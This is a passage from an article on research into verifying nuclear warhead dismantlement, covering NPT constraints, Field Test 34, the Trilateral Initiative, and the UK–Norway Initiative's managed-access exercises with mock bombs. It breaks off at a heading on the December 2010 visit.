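# Warhead dismantlement verification research by the UK–Norway Initiative and the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification

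## Why it is hard to confirm that a nuclear warhead has been dismantled

Warhead dismantlement verification means having outsiders confirm that a state has taken apart a nuclear warhead as promised, and that the warhead's plutonium and uranium have not gone back into a weapon. States have dismantled warheads for decades; the United States alone reports dismantling 11,683 between 1994 and 2020. But each state did this under its own control, and no foreign inspector has yet overseen the dismantling of a warhead under a treaty.

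Since 2007, the UK–Norway Initiative and the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of about 25 states, have studied how inspectors could confirm that a warhead has been dismantled. Neither programme was developing methods for an existing treaty. Both faced the problem that the more inspectors learn about an object, the surer they can be that it is a warhead, but the more they also learn about how to build one.

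### What a warhead contains and what dismantlement means

Designs differ, but most modern warheads share a layout. The first stage, called the primary, has a pit at its centre, which is a sphere of plutonium, highly enriched uranium or both. A shell of high explosive around the pit detonates on all sides at once and squeezes it until a nuclear explosion starts. That explosion sets off fusion in the secondary, a separate chamber full of fusion fuel. Engineers call the nuclear parts and their explosives together the physics package. A casing surrounds it, along with the electronics that arm and fire the weapon and, on some bombs, tail fins and a parachute.

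The US Department of Energy counts a warhead as dismantled once workers have separated its high explosives from its fissile material, the plutonium and uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) describes the American sequence. The military separates the weapon from its missile or aircraft and puts it in storage. The Department of Energy collects it and drives it to the Pantex plant in Texas, where staff check it with radiation detectors within 72 hours. Technicians remove the casing and electronics in one building, then move the physics package to a special cell and separate the explosive, the secondary and the pit. All this takes between five days and three weeks. Workers burn the explosives in the open air, put the pits in steel containers at Pantex, and send the secondaries to another plant in Tennessee. According to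 *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), Britain's Ministry of Defence uses a looser definition, under which a warhead is dismantled once it is unusable as a weapon. Dealing with the material afterwards, called "disposition", is a separate job.

*The role of non-nuclear weapons states in a disarmament regime* (Heireng and Enger, 2010), written for Norway's defence research institute, lists three things an inspector would have to establish: that the weapon held the right fissile material to begin with, that none of it went missing along the way, and that all of it was destroyed or put in suitable storage. Heireng and Enger consider it impossible for the inspector to have full access to the material throughout, though that would be ideal.

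### What earlier treaties counted

No US–Russian treaty that has entered into force has required checks that warheads have been dismantled. Cold War agreements mostly covered things that each side could see from a distance. Under the SALT accords of 1972 and 1979 (the United States never ratified the later one), each government relied on "national technical means", chiefly its own satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's. Satellites are good at finding missile silos but nearly useless for finding a warhead, which is small enough to fit in any bunker.

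The INF Treaty of 1987 introduced on-site inspection, and under it the two sides scrapped a whole class of ground-launched missiles and their launchers. START I, signed in 1991, added inspections of strategic forces and exchanges of data and tapes of the signals from missile tests. Inspectors under both treaties checked missiles, launchers and bases, but each country still decided for itself what happened to its warheads. The 2002 Moscow Treaty had no verification provisions. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, and its inspectors could visit bases and check how many warheads a missile carried. A warhead removed from its missile and put into storage no longer counted toward the limit, whether or not it was ever dismantled. New START was itself about to lapse in January 2026, when Petrovics (2026) urged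 the Trump administration to accept a Russian offer to extend it for a year.

### The conflict inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its about 190 parties into two classes. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China are nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Any other state that joins is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

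Article VI obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, and towards a treaty on general and complete disarmament "under strict and effective international control". On a close reading, the quoted phrase applies to the general disarmament treaty, but Heireng and Enger take it to cover nuclear disarmament too. They argue that checks the nuclear-weapon states carry out only on one another do not satisfy it. Their stronger argument is the practical one that states without nuclear weapons have little reason to believe in reductions that neither they nor any international body have observed.

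Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty complicate verification by non-nuclear-weapon states. Nuclear-weapon states may not hand over nuclear weapons or in any way help a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them (Article I), and non-nuclear-weapon states may not receive or make them (Article II). Neither article mentions inspectors, so what an inspector may see depends largely on how a government interprets the text. Anderson and colleagues report that many governments read Article I as a ban on passing on any design information revealed during verification. Some states, including the United Kingdom, go further and hold that the process must not reveal such information even to the inspector. On that reading, even a trusted Norwegian inspector may not look inside a British warhead.

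Chemical disarmament has no equivalent restriction. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention may share the composition of a nerve agent for peaceful purposes, such as designing protective equipment, and international inspectors regularly visit the relevant plants. But the mass, shape and isotopic make-up of the fissile material in a nuclear warhead are all secret. Isotopes are forms of an element that differ in mass, and their proportions determine whether plutonium or uranium is suitable for a weapon. Excluding the non-nuclear states would not help much, because nuclear-weapon states also keep these details from each other for national security reasons unrelated to the NPT.

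### The vocabulary of an inspection

Suppose a nuclear-weapon state announces that it will dismantle one warhead, stored in a closed container in a bunker.

The *host* is the state whose warheads and sites are under inspection. Britain, for example, would be the host if it opened its own bunker. The other party or parties send *inspectors*, such as a team of Norwegian scientists, to check the host's declaration. The inspectors enter under *managed access*, the planning and measures that let them into a sensitive place while protecting the host's secrets. The host might hang curtains over machinery along the route and require inspectors to have an escort.

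At the bunker, inspectors must establish that the first item to enter verification is the warhead the host declares it to be. This is called the *initialisation problem*. A host could cheat by presenting a convincing decoy and keeping the warhead while inspectors follow the decoy to its destruction. Heireng and Enger suggest a partial solution, in which inspectors confirm that the object holds enough weapons-grade material for a bomb and that this material permanently leaves the military stock. The host can then build one weapon fewer, whatever the object was. This is easier to verify, but it does not show that a particular warhead no longer exists.

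From then on the inspectors need a *chain of custody*, which is unbroken evidence that nobody has swapped or opened the item. This evidence comes from seals, tags, cameras and direct observation. For example, inspectors might fix a numbered seal to the container in the bunker and check that the seal is intact when the container reaches the dismantlement plant.

Inspectors have to measure radiation to learn anything about the contents, and an open measurement reveals a great deal. In July 1989 American scientists placed a detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of a warhead aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* and ran it for about 20 minutes. The full gamma-ray spectrum revealed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the enrichment of the uranium, and signs that the uranium had once been reactor fuel. Most analysts think this single reading revealed no sensitive design details, though a series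 of readings at different distances might have. Cliff and colleagues doubt that any government would permit the experiment today.

The usual solution is an *information barrier*, equipment and procedures that take the sensitive measurement and show the inspectors only an agreed unclassified result. For example, a sealed box might show a green light if the object passes and a red light if it fails. The box can test for an *attribute*, an agreed property of a warhead that a measurement can confirm, such as the presence of weapons-grade plutonium. Or it can compare the object with a *template*, a stored measurement of an item that both sides accept as genuine. Anderson and colleagues describe how the two sides could make a template. The host gathers several objects that it declares to be of one type, and the inspectors pick a few. A computer then checks that their spectra agree and stores the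 average under two locks, one for each side, without anyone seeing the data. A template is a more specific test than an attribute, but the inspectors still have to trust that the objects used to make it were warheads.

### Field Test 34

In the 1960s the United States offered to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union would move 40,000. Each side would take the uranium from weapons that it visibly destroyed. Before letting Soviet inspectors in, American officials wanted to know what those inspectors would learn. From June to October 1967, the Department of Defense and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency ran Field Test 34 at four working nuclear plants. American military personnel acted as the inspectors and examined 72 weapon shapes, 40 real and 32 fake, in teams of two or four and at four levels of access.

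| What inspectors could do with the weapon | Classified items exposed, whole test | Correct calls, real or fake |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the outside, weigh and measure | 34 | 48% |
| Also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 41 | 68% |
| Also take photographs and use neutron and gamma detectors | 60 | 75% |
| Also study X-ray plates | 112 | 80% |

The percentages come from Cliff and colleagues; the agency's own summary gives 49 and 81 per cent for the lowest and highest levels. At the lowest level the teams did no better than guessing. Since 40 of the 72 shapes were real, an inspector who called every one genuine would have scored 56 per cent. At the last step, X-ray plates nearly doubled the number of secrets on view, from 60 to 112, but raised accuracy by only five percentage points.

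Both columns need careful interpretation. Nobody tried to hide classified features during the test, so a host that prepared its site would have exposed fewer of them. The planners had also built one kind of fake that they expected even the X-rays to miss, so they did not expect a perfect score.

The inspectors did much worse in the laboratory. When they analysed the recovered plutonium and uranium on the host's premises, plant staff secretly swapped samples or adjusted instruments 187 times. The inspectors caught seven of these, mostly because equipment broke down or laboratory staff made mistakes. A team of three professional scientists caught none. Dust was a problem for the host, because one team picked up a tiny radioactive sample in a work area that staff had already cleaned, and its analysis revealed classified information.

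Planners expected from the start that convincing an inspector would mean revealing some secrets. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) concluded that a purpose-built facility, with masked weapons and little access, could protect most classified information. But it also concluded that inspectors would need "complete access" to the destruction process to be reasonably certain that the weapons were real.

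Thirty years later, a Department of Energy study group found the same trade-off while preparing for a third START treaty, which was never concluded. Monitoring only the storage areas and the road to the plant would be easy to negotiate but would give low confidence. Watching the disassembly itself, with classified data in view, would give high confidence, but the group thought Russia was unlikely to accept it. The group also found that inspectors could confirm dismantlement well enough if the object arriving at Pantex was a real warhead. Showing that it was real would be very difficult, and might require starting the chain of custody at the military base.

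### The Trilateral Initiative

Neither exercise had used an information barrier. The first serious attempt to build one for international inspectors was the Trilateral Initiative, launched in September 1996 by the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear plants. It aimed to find out how the IAEA could monitor plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons while the material was still in classified form.

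Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the United States and Russia needed a new verification system because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had designed its ordinary safeguards for peaceful material. A state could also withdraw material it had offered voluntarily under the existing arrangements. The partners reviewed every measurement method the IAEA might use and found that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

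When first deciding how much to verify, the partners agreed that the IAEA would accept classified components without trying to establish that these came from warheads, so they did not address the initialisation problem. They rejected two other options as too risky for security and non-proliferation: tracking warheads from the point they came off their missiles, and trying to confirm that each component came from a warhead of a stated model.

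The partners settled on three attributes for plutonium. The object had to contain plutonium, its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be 0.1 or less, and the plutonium's mass had to exceed a minimum agreed for each facility. The ratio separates weapons-grade plutonium from the plutonium that power reactors ordinarily produce. Ignoring minor isotopes, a ratio of 0.1 means about 91 per cent plutonium-239, slightly below the 93 per cent that defines weapons-grade material in *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. A gamma-ray detector identified the plutonium and measured the isotope ratio, a neutron counter helped to work out the mass, and the inspectors saw only whether the object had passed or failed. The partners built and demonstrated a prototype, but did no comparable work on uranium.

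In September 2002 the IAEA's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told its members that the experts of all three parties considered the technical solutions adequate. By then the Bush and Putin governments had decided to end the work. Cliff and colleagues give several reasons, none of which is a fault in the measuring equipment. The United States wanted to submit whole pits, while Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA failed to get permission to negotiate an agreement, and a separate US–Russian plutonium deal in 2000 had drawn political attention away.

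Some technical questions remained open. The partners had not settled how an inspector could know that nobody had tampered with the equipment. They favoured having the host states build several identical copies, so that the IAEA could take one away to examine and seal the rest. They also had not agreed what to do if an object failed. No state ever placed material under the system, though Rockwood and Shea (2015), in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that its model legal agreement could still serve as a basis for new ones.

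### The two programmes

The UK–Norway Initiative began in 2007 as the first joint research on dismantlement verification between a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state. Britain's Ministry of Defence and its Atomic Weapons Establishment worked with four Norwegian institutes, and VERTIC, a London research organisation, took part as an independent observer. They studied whether inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could follow a dismantlement with confidence while both governments kept to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their research concentrated on managed access and a new information barrier.

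The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental organisation, started the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification in 2014. It brings together states with and without nuclear weapons in working groups and, later, in practical exercises. It aims to develop procedures and technologies that many states could accept for verifying every stage from a warhead's removal from a missile to the storage or disposal of its parts.

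## Setting up joint research between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state

Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allow British and Norwegian scientists to do research together, as long as none of it helps Norway towards a nuclear weapon. The two governments stayed within the law by keeping all joint work unclassified and planning it so that it did not depend on knowledge of weapons. The work began as a British project with no foreign partner, and reaching this arrangement took more than eight years.

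### From a defence review to an open offer

In its Strategic Defence Review of July 1998, Britain's Labour government decided to keep the country's nuclear weapons but also promised to develop ways of verifying reductions in them. Ministers gave the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), whose staff assemble and take apart British warheads, about 18 months to find out what skills and technology this would need and how much of that Britain already had.

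The resulting study, AWE's *Confidence, Security and Verification* (2000), proposed a research programme. AWE's scientists thought the initialisation problem would be the hardest part. Britain announced the programme in May 2000 at the NPT Review Conference, which the treaty's parties hold every five years. British officials argued there that arrangements existed for detecting nuclear tests and for checking that non-nuclear-weapon states were not building bombs, but not for checking that a state had dismantled a weapon.

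Over the next five years AWE measured the radiation and heat from British warheads and tracked retired ones through the plant until they were dismantled. The United Kingdom's *Verification of nuclear disarmament* (2005) reports that a combination of sensors could tell different types of warhead apart. AWE's scientists also tried to work out a warhead's design from the raw readings and, according to Cliff and colleagues, concluded that this might be possible. So AWE could not simply give a foreign partner a copy of the data.

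Britain presented these results at the 2005 Review Conference and invited other governments to work with it. The conference ended without an agreed final document. Des Browne, who became defence secretary in 2006, writes in a preface to Cliff and colleagues' report that many states thought the nuclear powers had lost interest in disarming. He says Britain hoped joint research would help restore confidence in the treaty.

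### Norway's reply

In 2006 Norway set up a study group of experts from several research institutes to look for disarmament work that scientists from nuclear and non-nuclear states could do together. Late that year Norway's radiation protection authority began discussing a technical exchange with Britain's Ministry of Defence and VERTIC, the London research organisation. The study group also reviewed what Britain had published and had two main complaints.

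The group wanted non-nuclear-weapon states involved early in the design of information barriers. Almost all discussion of these barriers had taken place among government scientists in nuclear-weapon states, so other countries might not believe the results even if the equipment worked perfectly. The group also asked whether non-nuclear-weapon states could help with manufacturing, since nuclear-weapon states usually insist on making any equipment that goes near their warheads.

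The other complaint was that AWE had started from the technology it already had instead of asking what verification required. The reviewers thought the British papers had also neglected people, who appeared mainly as security risks. An inspector can misuse a detector or misunderstand its purpose, and inspectors and hosts can also come to trust each other. The group preferred simple, familiar devices that only record the radiation an object gives off, rather than ones that fire radiation into it.

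Both complaints correspond to parts of the programme that followed. In early 2007, scientists and officials from the two countries met and agreed on two projects. They would design an information barrier together and hold practical exercises in managed access, with people playing hosts and inspectors.

Four Norwegian bodies attended that meeting: the Institute for Energy Technology, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority, and NORSAR, which does seismic research and handles Norway's data for the nuclear test ban. AWE supplied the British scientists. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the British Ministry of Defence, which also runs Britain's nuclear forces, funded the research (Høibråten, 2011, *NWS and NNWS*) and oversaw it.

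VERTIC had helped to start the talks, and it became the independent observer once the research began. Its staff sat in on the planning, watched the exercises and then published the fullest outside account of them, in a report by Cliff and colleagues. VERTIC had some ties to the participants. Its funders at the time included the British and Norwegian foreign ministries and the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority, although an American foundation, the Carnegie Corporation, paid for the report. Andreas Persbo, who wrote the report with two others, had also co-written one of the Norwegian group's reviews. Cliff and colleagues still criticised the project in several places, including for doing too little work on how inspectors could know that nobody had tampered with their equipment. VERTIC's role shrank after 2010, as the two governments became used to working together.

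### Keeping weapon knowledge out

A joint team began planning the exercises in 2007. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), each government checked its part against Articles I and II at the outset and throughout. The planners adopted several safeguards, each of which made the exercises less like a real inspection.

The UK–Norway planners invented a nuclear-armed country, Torland, and a non-nuclear one, Luvania. Under an imaginary treaty called the Portland Pact, Torland had promised to dismantle its ten remaining "Odin" bombs. Luvania would send inspectors to watch the dismantlement of one of them. The planners wrote histories, economies and security concerns for both countries, and gave Torland a record of nuclear tests. They wrote a procedure for carrying out the pact but never drafted the pact. They gave Torland's weapons laboratory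 generic facilities that any nuclear weapons complex might have, such as a store and a disassembly building.

The fictional scenario let the players argue about what an inspector may see without discussing British warheads or buildings. But it also settled in advance many questions that real negotiators would dispute. Torland had volunteered for inspection, and Luvania had no obligations in return. The planners also did not have anyone cheat, whereas American evaders had done so in Field Test 34. The exercises could therefore test whether the procedures were workable with a willing host, but not whether they would detect cheating.

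The planners also reversed the roles. In the exercises of December 2008 and June 2009, Norway played the nuclear-weapon state and Britain sent inspectors to a Norwegian nuclear site set up to look like a weapons plant. The Norwegian hosts could not reveal how a warhead is built because they had never worked with one, and each team had to argue from the other's position. But the hosts had to guess what a nuclear-weapon state would want to hide. Cliff and colleagues note that the hosts protected what they judged most sensitive.

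In December 2010 the partners held a shorter exercise at an AWE site in Britain, with Britain as the host and Norway as the inspector. They used a building that had no part in dismantling British warheads. The Norwegians had by then spent two years playing the host, but participants later told Tom Plant, a nuclear policy researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, that this exercise had been a turning point. They understood only then that the security problems their British colleagues kept raising were genuine.

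The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope that cannot be used as bomb fuel, instead of plutonium. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* explains that this left both sides free to discuss every technical problem in building the detector. It also made detection much easier, because the first British–Norwegian instrument only had to detect cobalt, whereas the Trilateral Initiative's prototype had tested for three attributes. But cobalt has no weapons grade, so the partners could not use it to practise telling weapons-grade plutonium from other plutonium, and they had to move on to real plutonium after 2010.

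Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) states that in developing the instrument, the two sides never discussed or used information that could help anyone make a weapon, even by implication. This rule still left room for joint research, because many of the problems can be described in general terms. For example, a scientist can work out how to seal a container without knowing exactly what is inside.

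The rule did more harm to work on the initialisation problem, which concerns the particular object in the container. An instrument cannot check that an object holds more than a minimum mass of plutonium unless the host is willing to disclose something about the mass. Cliff and colleagues add that the partners worried mostly about secrets leaking during the exercise itself, and less about what a real inspection might reveal. Because the exercises contained no real weapon secrets, they could not produce a count of exposed items like the one from Field Test 34.

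### The classified programme with the United States

Throughout this period Britain also had the United States as a partner. The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement allows the two countries to exchange classified information about nuclear weapons, and Articles I and II of the NPT put few limits on what two nuclear-weapon states may tell each other. Their weapons scientists first met to discuss verification at AWE in October 2000, a few months after AWE had finished its study. The *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2015), issued by the US Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration and Britain's Ministry of Defence, describes the first 15 years of this work.

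The agreement let the scientists test unproven equipment on real warheads, because any readings someone saw if an information barrier failed were already cleared for exchange and would stay protected. The teams began with warheads that Britain was then dismantling.

| Date and place | What the teams measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| April 2001, AWE | British warheads and their components, during dismantlement | Radiation measurements could give useful information for verification |
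| March 2003, AWE | Classified British objects in sealed containers, which the teams had to identify | Several American and British systems looked promising, but other radiation in a working plant needed careful measurement |
| June 2005, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Classified and unclassified American objects, again unidentified | Each technique confirmed some of the declared attributes and none confirmed all |
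| September 2010, Idaho National Laboratory | Unclassified objects, using techniques that fire radiation into the object | No single technique identified every object |
| 2013 and 2014, AWE | A mock warhead with real fissile material, then the same material in other arrangements | One system's estimate of the minimum plutonium mass depended heavily on assumptions about the object |

At Livermore, everyone saw all the data and discussed whether it matched a set of sample declarations. The organisers then revealed what each object was, so the scientists could see where they had gone wrong. Norwegians could not have attended under Britain's reading of the NPT.

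The Americans also gained from the arrangement, because their scientists rarely had the chance to use their detectors on a warhead from outside their own arsenal. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, deduces that the warhead being dismantled in the early campaigns must have been Chevaline, a British design that armed the country's submarines until the mid-1990s.

The two countries also practised inspections in working weapons plants. A mock inspection in 2002 explored whether foreigners without security clearance could enter the most sensitive part of AWE. Britain told the other NPT parties about it in 2004, and the joint report later disclosed that an American team had played the visitors. At a return exercise in 2006 at Pantex, the American dismantlement plant, both sides learned that careful preparation could make controlled access possible, but concluded that the hosts could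 not have given the same access in an unclassified visit. This seriously limits how far the American results apply to inspectors from a country like Norway. In a third exercise in Britain in 2008, the teams had no working information barrier, so a physicist from Livermore did its job by hand.

The largest exercise finished in November 2011 at Burghfield, AWE's warhead assembly plant. Over the previous 18 months, British and American teams had played two invented nuclear-armed countries and negotiated an agreement to reduce their arsenals. American inspectors then monitored British staff in a working nuclear facility as they dismantled a detailed mock-up of a nuclear device, which contained real fissile material and imitation explosives.

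To show that nobody had removed or swapped any material, the teams set up a "room within a room" by surrounding the disassembly area with a controlled boundary of tamper-revealing panels, cameras, seals and radiation detectors at the exits. Inspectors could then account for whatever crossed the boundary. The exercise also showed that it was hard to satisfy both sides about the equipment, because the host wanted to be certain that it would not reveal sensitive information and the inspectors wanted to be certain that its readings were accurate.

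Even in the 2011 US–UK exercise, where the two countries could exchange classified information, the planners used fictional countries and a mock-up. Some of the artificiality in the Norwegian exercises therefore came from the difficulty of staging an inspection when there is no treaty to verify, and had little to do with the NPT. But the Americans and British could put real fissile material inside the mock-up and hold the exercise in a real warhead facility. Plant believes the 2011 exercise strongly influenced British thinking about dismantlement in the following years.

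Both governments conclude in the joint report that monitoring warheads and their dismantlement is technically feasible, but that many problems of classification, access and law remain. Although they are judging their own programme, the measurements support the claim of technical feasibility better than the Norwegian exercises could.

### What Norway contributed

Norway had added little technically by 2010. The partners had held two exercises and built a simple instrument that could detect a radioactive source. Plant considers these achievements slight compared with American work in the same years, and sees the value of the early collaboration more in its having taken place than in its results.

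However, the American programme did not resolve the Norwegian study group's complaint about information barriers. Britain and the United States are close allies who both have nuclear weapons. If their scientists agree that an instrument works, a government without nuclear weapons has to take their word for it. Norwegian scientists helped design the British–Norwegian instrument and built one of its two prototypes, so at least one non-nuclear-weapon state had its own reasons to trust or distrust the result.

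Norway and the United Kingdom also reported in 2010 that the Norwegians had challenged some long-standing British opinions. The study group's blunt reviews make this plausible, even though governments tend to be polite about each other in joint papers. The British also influenced the Norwegians, who changed their minds in December 2010. This second kind of influence may matter more for a future treaty, because a nuclear-weapon state will refuse some inspectors' requests, and the inspectors' governments will have to decide whether it is being honest about why. An American team already knows what kind of warhead information has to be kept secret, so its acceptance of a British refusal would be weak evidence of how other countries would react.

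The collaboration also set a precedent. Plant recalls that both governments at first faced scrutiny over whether they might break the NPT, even by accident, and that neither knew how the other worked. By 2019 joint research of this kind seemed unremarkable, which Plant counts as a success for the initiative. The partners had begun to involve other countries by December 2011, when they held a workshop in London for 12 non-nuclear-weapon states and the United States. They invited arms control negotiators, inspectors, and managers who control foreign inspectors' access to sensitive sites (UK-Norway Initiative, 2012).

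The partners thought a non-nuclear-weapon state could help maintain the chain of custody, but in 2010 they could not say what part it might play in solving the initialisation problem. Progress on that problem depends on measuring real warheads, which only the British and Americans could do together.

### Why Britain wanted a partner

Cliff and colleagues report that one important British aim was to show non-nuclear-weapon states how complicated dismantlement is. Working out practical inspection procedures would be a bonus.

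Plant adds a domestic political motive. The Labour Party had long been divided over nuclear weapons and had once lost an election on a promise to give them up. In 1997 it won on a manifesto that promised to keep them and to press for "mutual, balanced and verifiable" reductions. In December 2006 the government proposed to extend the life of its Trident missiles and start work on replacing the submarines that carry them. Parliament approved the plan in March 2007 by a majority of 248, but only with the votes of the Conservative opposition. More than a quarter of Labour members of parliament voted against it.

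The first talks with Norway took place in those months. In June 2007 the foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said that Britain should become a "disarmament laboratory". Plant argues that the research helped Labour's leaders offer their sceptics a balanced policy, in which Britain would keep its weapons while publicly preparing for a time when it could give them up under inspection.

Plant calls this reading "rather cynical" and warns against treating it as the whole truth. Beckett, Browne and the prime minister, Tony Blair, were not committed enthusiasts for nuclear weapons. Blair later wrote that he saw the force of the practical case against Trident but thought giving it up would be too great a risk and too great a loss of national standing. Plant argues that the evidence suggests these ministers made a hard choice with some reluctance and still wanted to do something useful for disarmament.

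The dates also count against a purely political explanation. AWE began its study in 1998, and Britain made its open offer nearly two years before the Trident vote. Labour's divisions may explain why Britain publicised its work with Norway, but they do not explain why it had been measuring warheads with the Americans since 2001. Britain kept quiet about the American programme for over a decade, so the government could win no credit for it within the Labour Party. Plant attributes part of the silence to tact towards George W. Bush's administration, which was unenthusiastic about verification that did not rely solely on a country's own capabilities. But the silence lasted into Barack Obama's second term, and Plant does not think tact towards the Bush administration fully explains that.

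## Getting inspectors into a nuclear weapons site

Before inspectors can measure a warhead, the host has to let them into the building that holds it. Britain and Norway practised this three times between 2008 and 2010, using their invented countries and a mock bomb that contained cobalt.

| Date | Place | Host | Inspectors | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | Norwegian nuclear site | Norway | Britain | Get to know the site and negotiate the terms of a later inspection |
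| June 2009 | The same Norwegian site | Norway | Britain | Follow one mock bomb through dismantlement and into storage |
| December 2010 | Low-security building at an AWE site | Britain | Norway | Get to know one storage building and plan how to monitor it |

### How managed access works

The host and the inspectors first agree on the purpose of a visit. Inspectors can confirm only what the host has declared, and the host prefers a narrow purpose, such as checking one storeroom. The inspectors want to know how the storeroom fits into the whole dismantlement process, because a cheating host could divert a warhead on its way in or out. Norway and the United Kingdom reported in 2015 that inspectors in the exercises had struggled to work out what they needed at a particular building when they knew little about the rest of the weapons complex.

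The host then works out what a visitor could learn in each room on the route, by eye, with a detector, or by combining facts that are harmless on their own. Combinations are hard to judge while requests are still coming in. The Norwegian hosts often agreed to requests only "in principle", which lets a host hold back its final answer until it has heard them all. Cliff and colleagues point out that this also gives the host an excuse to back out later, so inspectors cannot plan much around such a promise.

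The NPT stops a host from telling a non-nuclear-weapon state how to build a warhead, but it does not stop it from explaining how guards protect a building. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest that the two sides could exchange some security information and keep it from the public. The host could then change its security arrangements to compensate for what it had disclosed.

The host removes or covers whatever has to stay secret. Covering a machine is convenient for the host, but a covered machine could conceal a shielded box for smuggling plutonium out of the room, or a radioactive source meant to fool a detector. Inspectors would normally seal anything they could not examine, but they cannot seal tools that technicians need for the dismantlement. The partners encountered this problem in 2009 and did not solve it.

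Inside the secure area, escorts lead the inspectors along a fixed route. The host wants a small group and a short visit. The inspectors want to walk around the outside of a room and see what is next door, to check for a second exit. Earth-covered buildings are especially hard to check because the earth could hide a cavity. Safety rules also limit how many people may enter an area with explosives. These limits are genuine, but Cliff and colleagues note that a cynical host could use them as a pretext for restricting access.

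Hosts have reason to worry that an inspector's detector might contain a hidden recorder, and inspectors that a host's detector might give false readings. In all three exercises the host supplied everything the teams used in the secure area. Inspectors handed over their phones, were searched and changed their clothes (in 2009 they only pretended to change). Changing clothes also makes it harder to carry out the kind of radioactive dust that revealed a secret in Field Test 34. The hosts in Norway also banned tissues, even though several inspectors had severe colds.

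Inspectors need written evidence to convince their own government, and the host needs to know what that evidence reveals. The hosts therefore issued numbered notepads, collected them at the exit and read the notes before releasing them. In Norway the inspectors also had a room outside the secure area, where they could use their own computers. They could get handwritten notes and photographs of seals to this room fairly easily, but the partners doubted that a real host would let electronic equipment or complex data files through.

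The two teams in Norway met in the inspectors' room every morning to go over the day's work and settle disputes. The Norwegian hosts granted access unless they could find a security or proliferation reason to refuse, but their own head of security bitterly opposed this and wanted the British to justify each request for information. Cliff and colleagues think a host must explain its refusals, because inspectors will judge a restriction by the explanation given for it. Disputes still unresolved at the end of the visit go into the inspectors' written report, on which the host may comment.

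### The visits to Norway in 2008 and 2009

The Norwegian hosts held a rehearsal in November 2008, with British staff present, and found they still had a great deal to do. The UK–Norway Initiative's *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (2009) calls this rehearsal indispensable. When the British inspectors came in December, the hosts gave them access training and presentations, negotiated with them, and showed them the explosives stores, the dismantlement area and the repository for nuclear material.

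The British had prepared carefully and wanted to trace the bomb's route, find the weak points in the chain of custody, and agree on seals and measurements for those points. They insisted on two safeguards at each one in case one safeguard failed. They also kept reminding the hosts that the plan would have to satisfy other countries and that its success depended on the hosts' cooperation.

The Norwegian hosts refused at least one request from the inspectors, who wanted to use the radiation instrument on the bomb outside its container to be sure the reading came from the bomb and not from something else in the box. The Norwegians suspected a trick. The inspectors were a friendly team with no interest in building a weapon, but they admitted that they had partly wanted more time to look at the bomb's shape, which was more than they strictly needed to see.

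By the end of the visit the teams had a draft agreement on how to monitor the dismantlement. It lacked detail in several places, and there was no time for another round of negotiation before June. The planners asked the British what was missing and filled the gaps themselves by writing minutes of an imaginary meeting. Many British players never read the minutes, and some of the Norwegians found it hard to absorb a document they had not helped to write. As a result, the teams had to settle many details in June before monitoring could begin.

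The dismantlement in June 2009 took several days, and technicians did the sensitive work out of the inspectors' sight. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2010), the inspectors first swept the empty rooms with gamma and neutron detectors and put seals on the inside. They then checked every person and object that went in or out, apart from sealed containers that the host declared to hold the bomb or its parts. After each stage, they used the information barrier to confirm that the right container still held the cobalt, and ordinary detectors to confirm that the others held nothing radioactive. They swept the rooms again when the work was over.

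The host had supplied the seals, so the inspectors needed a way to tell whether anyone had replaced one. They glued glitter to each seal and photographed the random pattern. Later they took a second photograph and flicked between the two on a computer screen, so that any change would show up as a flicker. This method worked very well, but some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found it almost impossible to seal a vehicle to their satisfaction.

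At one point the inspectors found that someone had disturbed their seals. Footage from cameras imagined for the exercise showed that a site employee, whom nobody had briefed, had pulled on a door. In a real plant, the host might not have allowed a camera there.

The agreement required Norwegian staff to take all the measurements under British supervision, but because of a misunderstanding the inspectors took them all themselves. The hosts also had too few people to act as both escorts and technical helpers, and some inspectors were able to take measurements unobserved.

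Both teams nevertheless reported success. The British had "a high degree of confidence" that the declared objects had gone through the declared process, though they could not confirm that the bomb was of the type the host had declared. The Norwegians were satisfied that they had not compromised their national security. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with their loss of control over the measurements, and would have been harder to reconcile if the building had held a real secret. The British finding also deserves some caution, because the participants themselves identified several points at which the host might have diverted material, and Cliff and colleagues think the hosts' openness contributed to the inspectors' confidence.

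### The failed visit of December 2010

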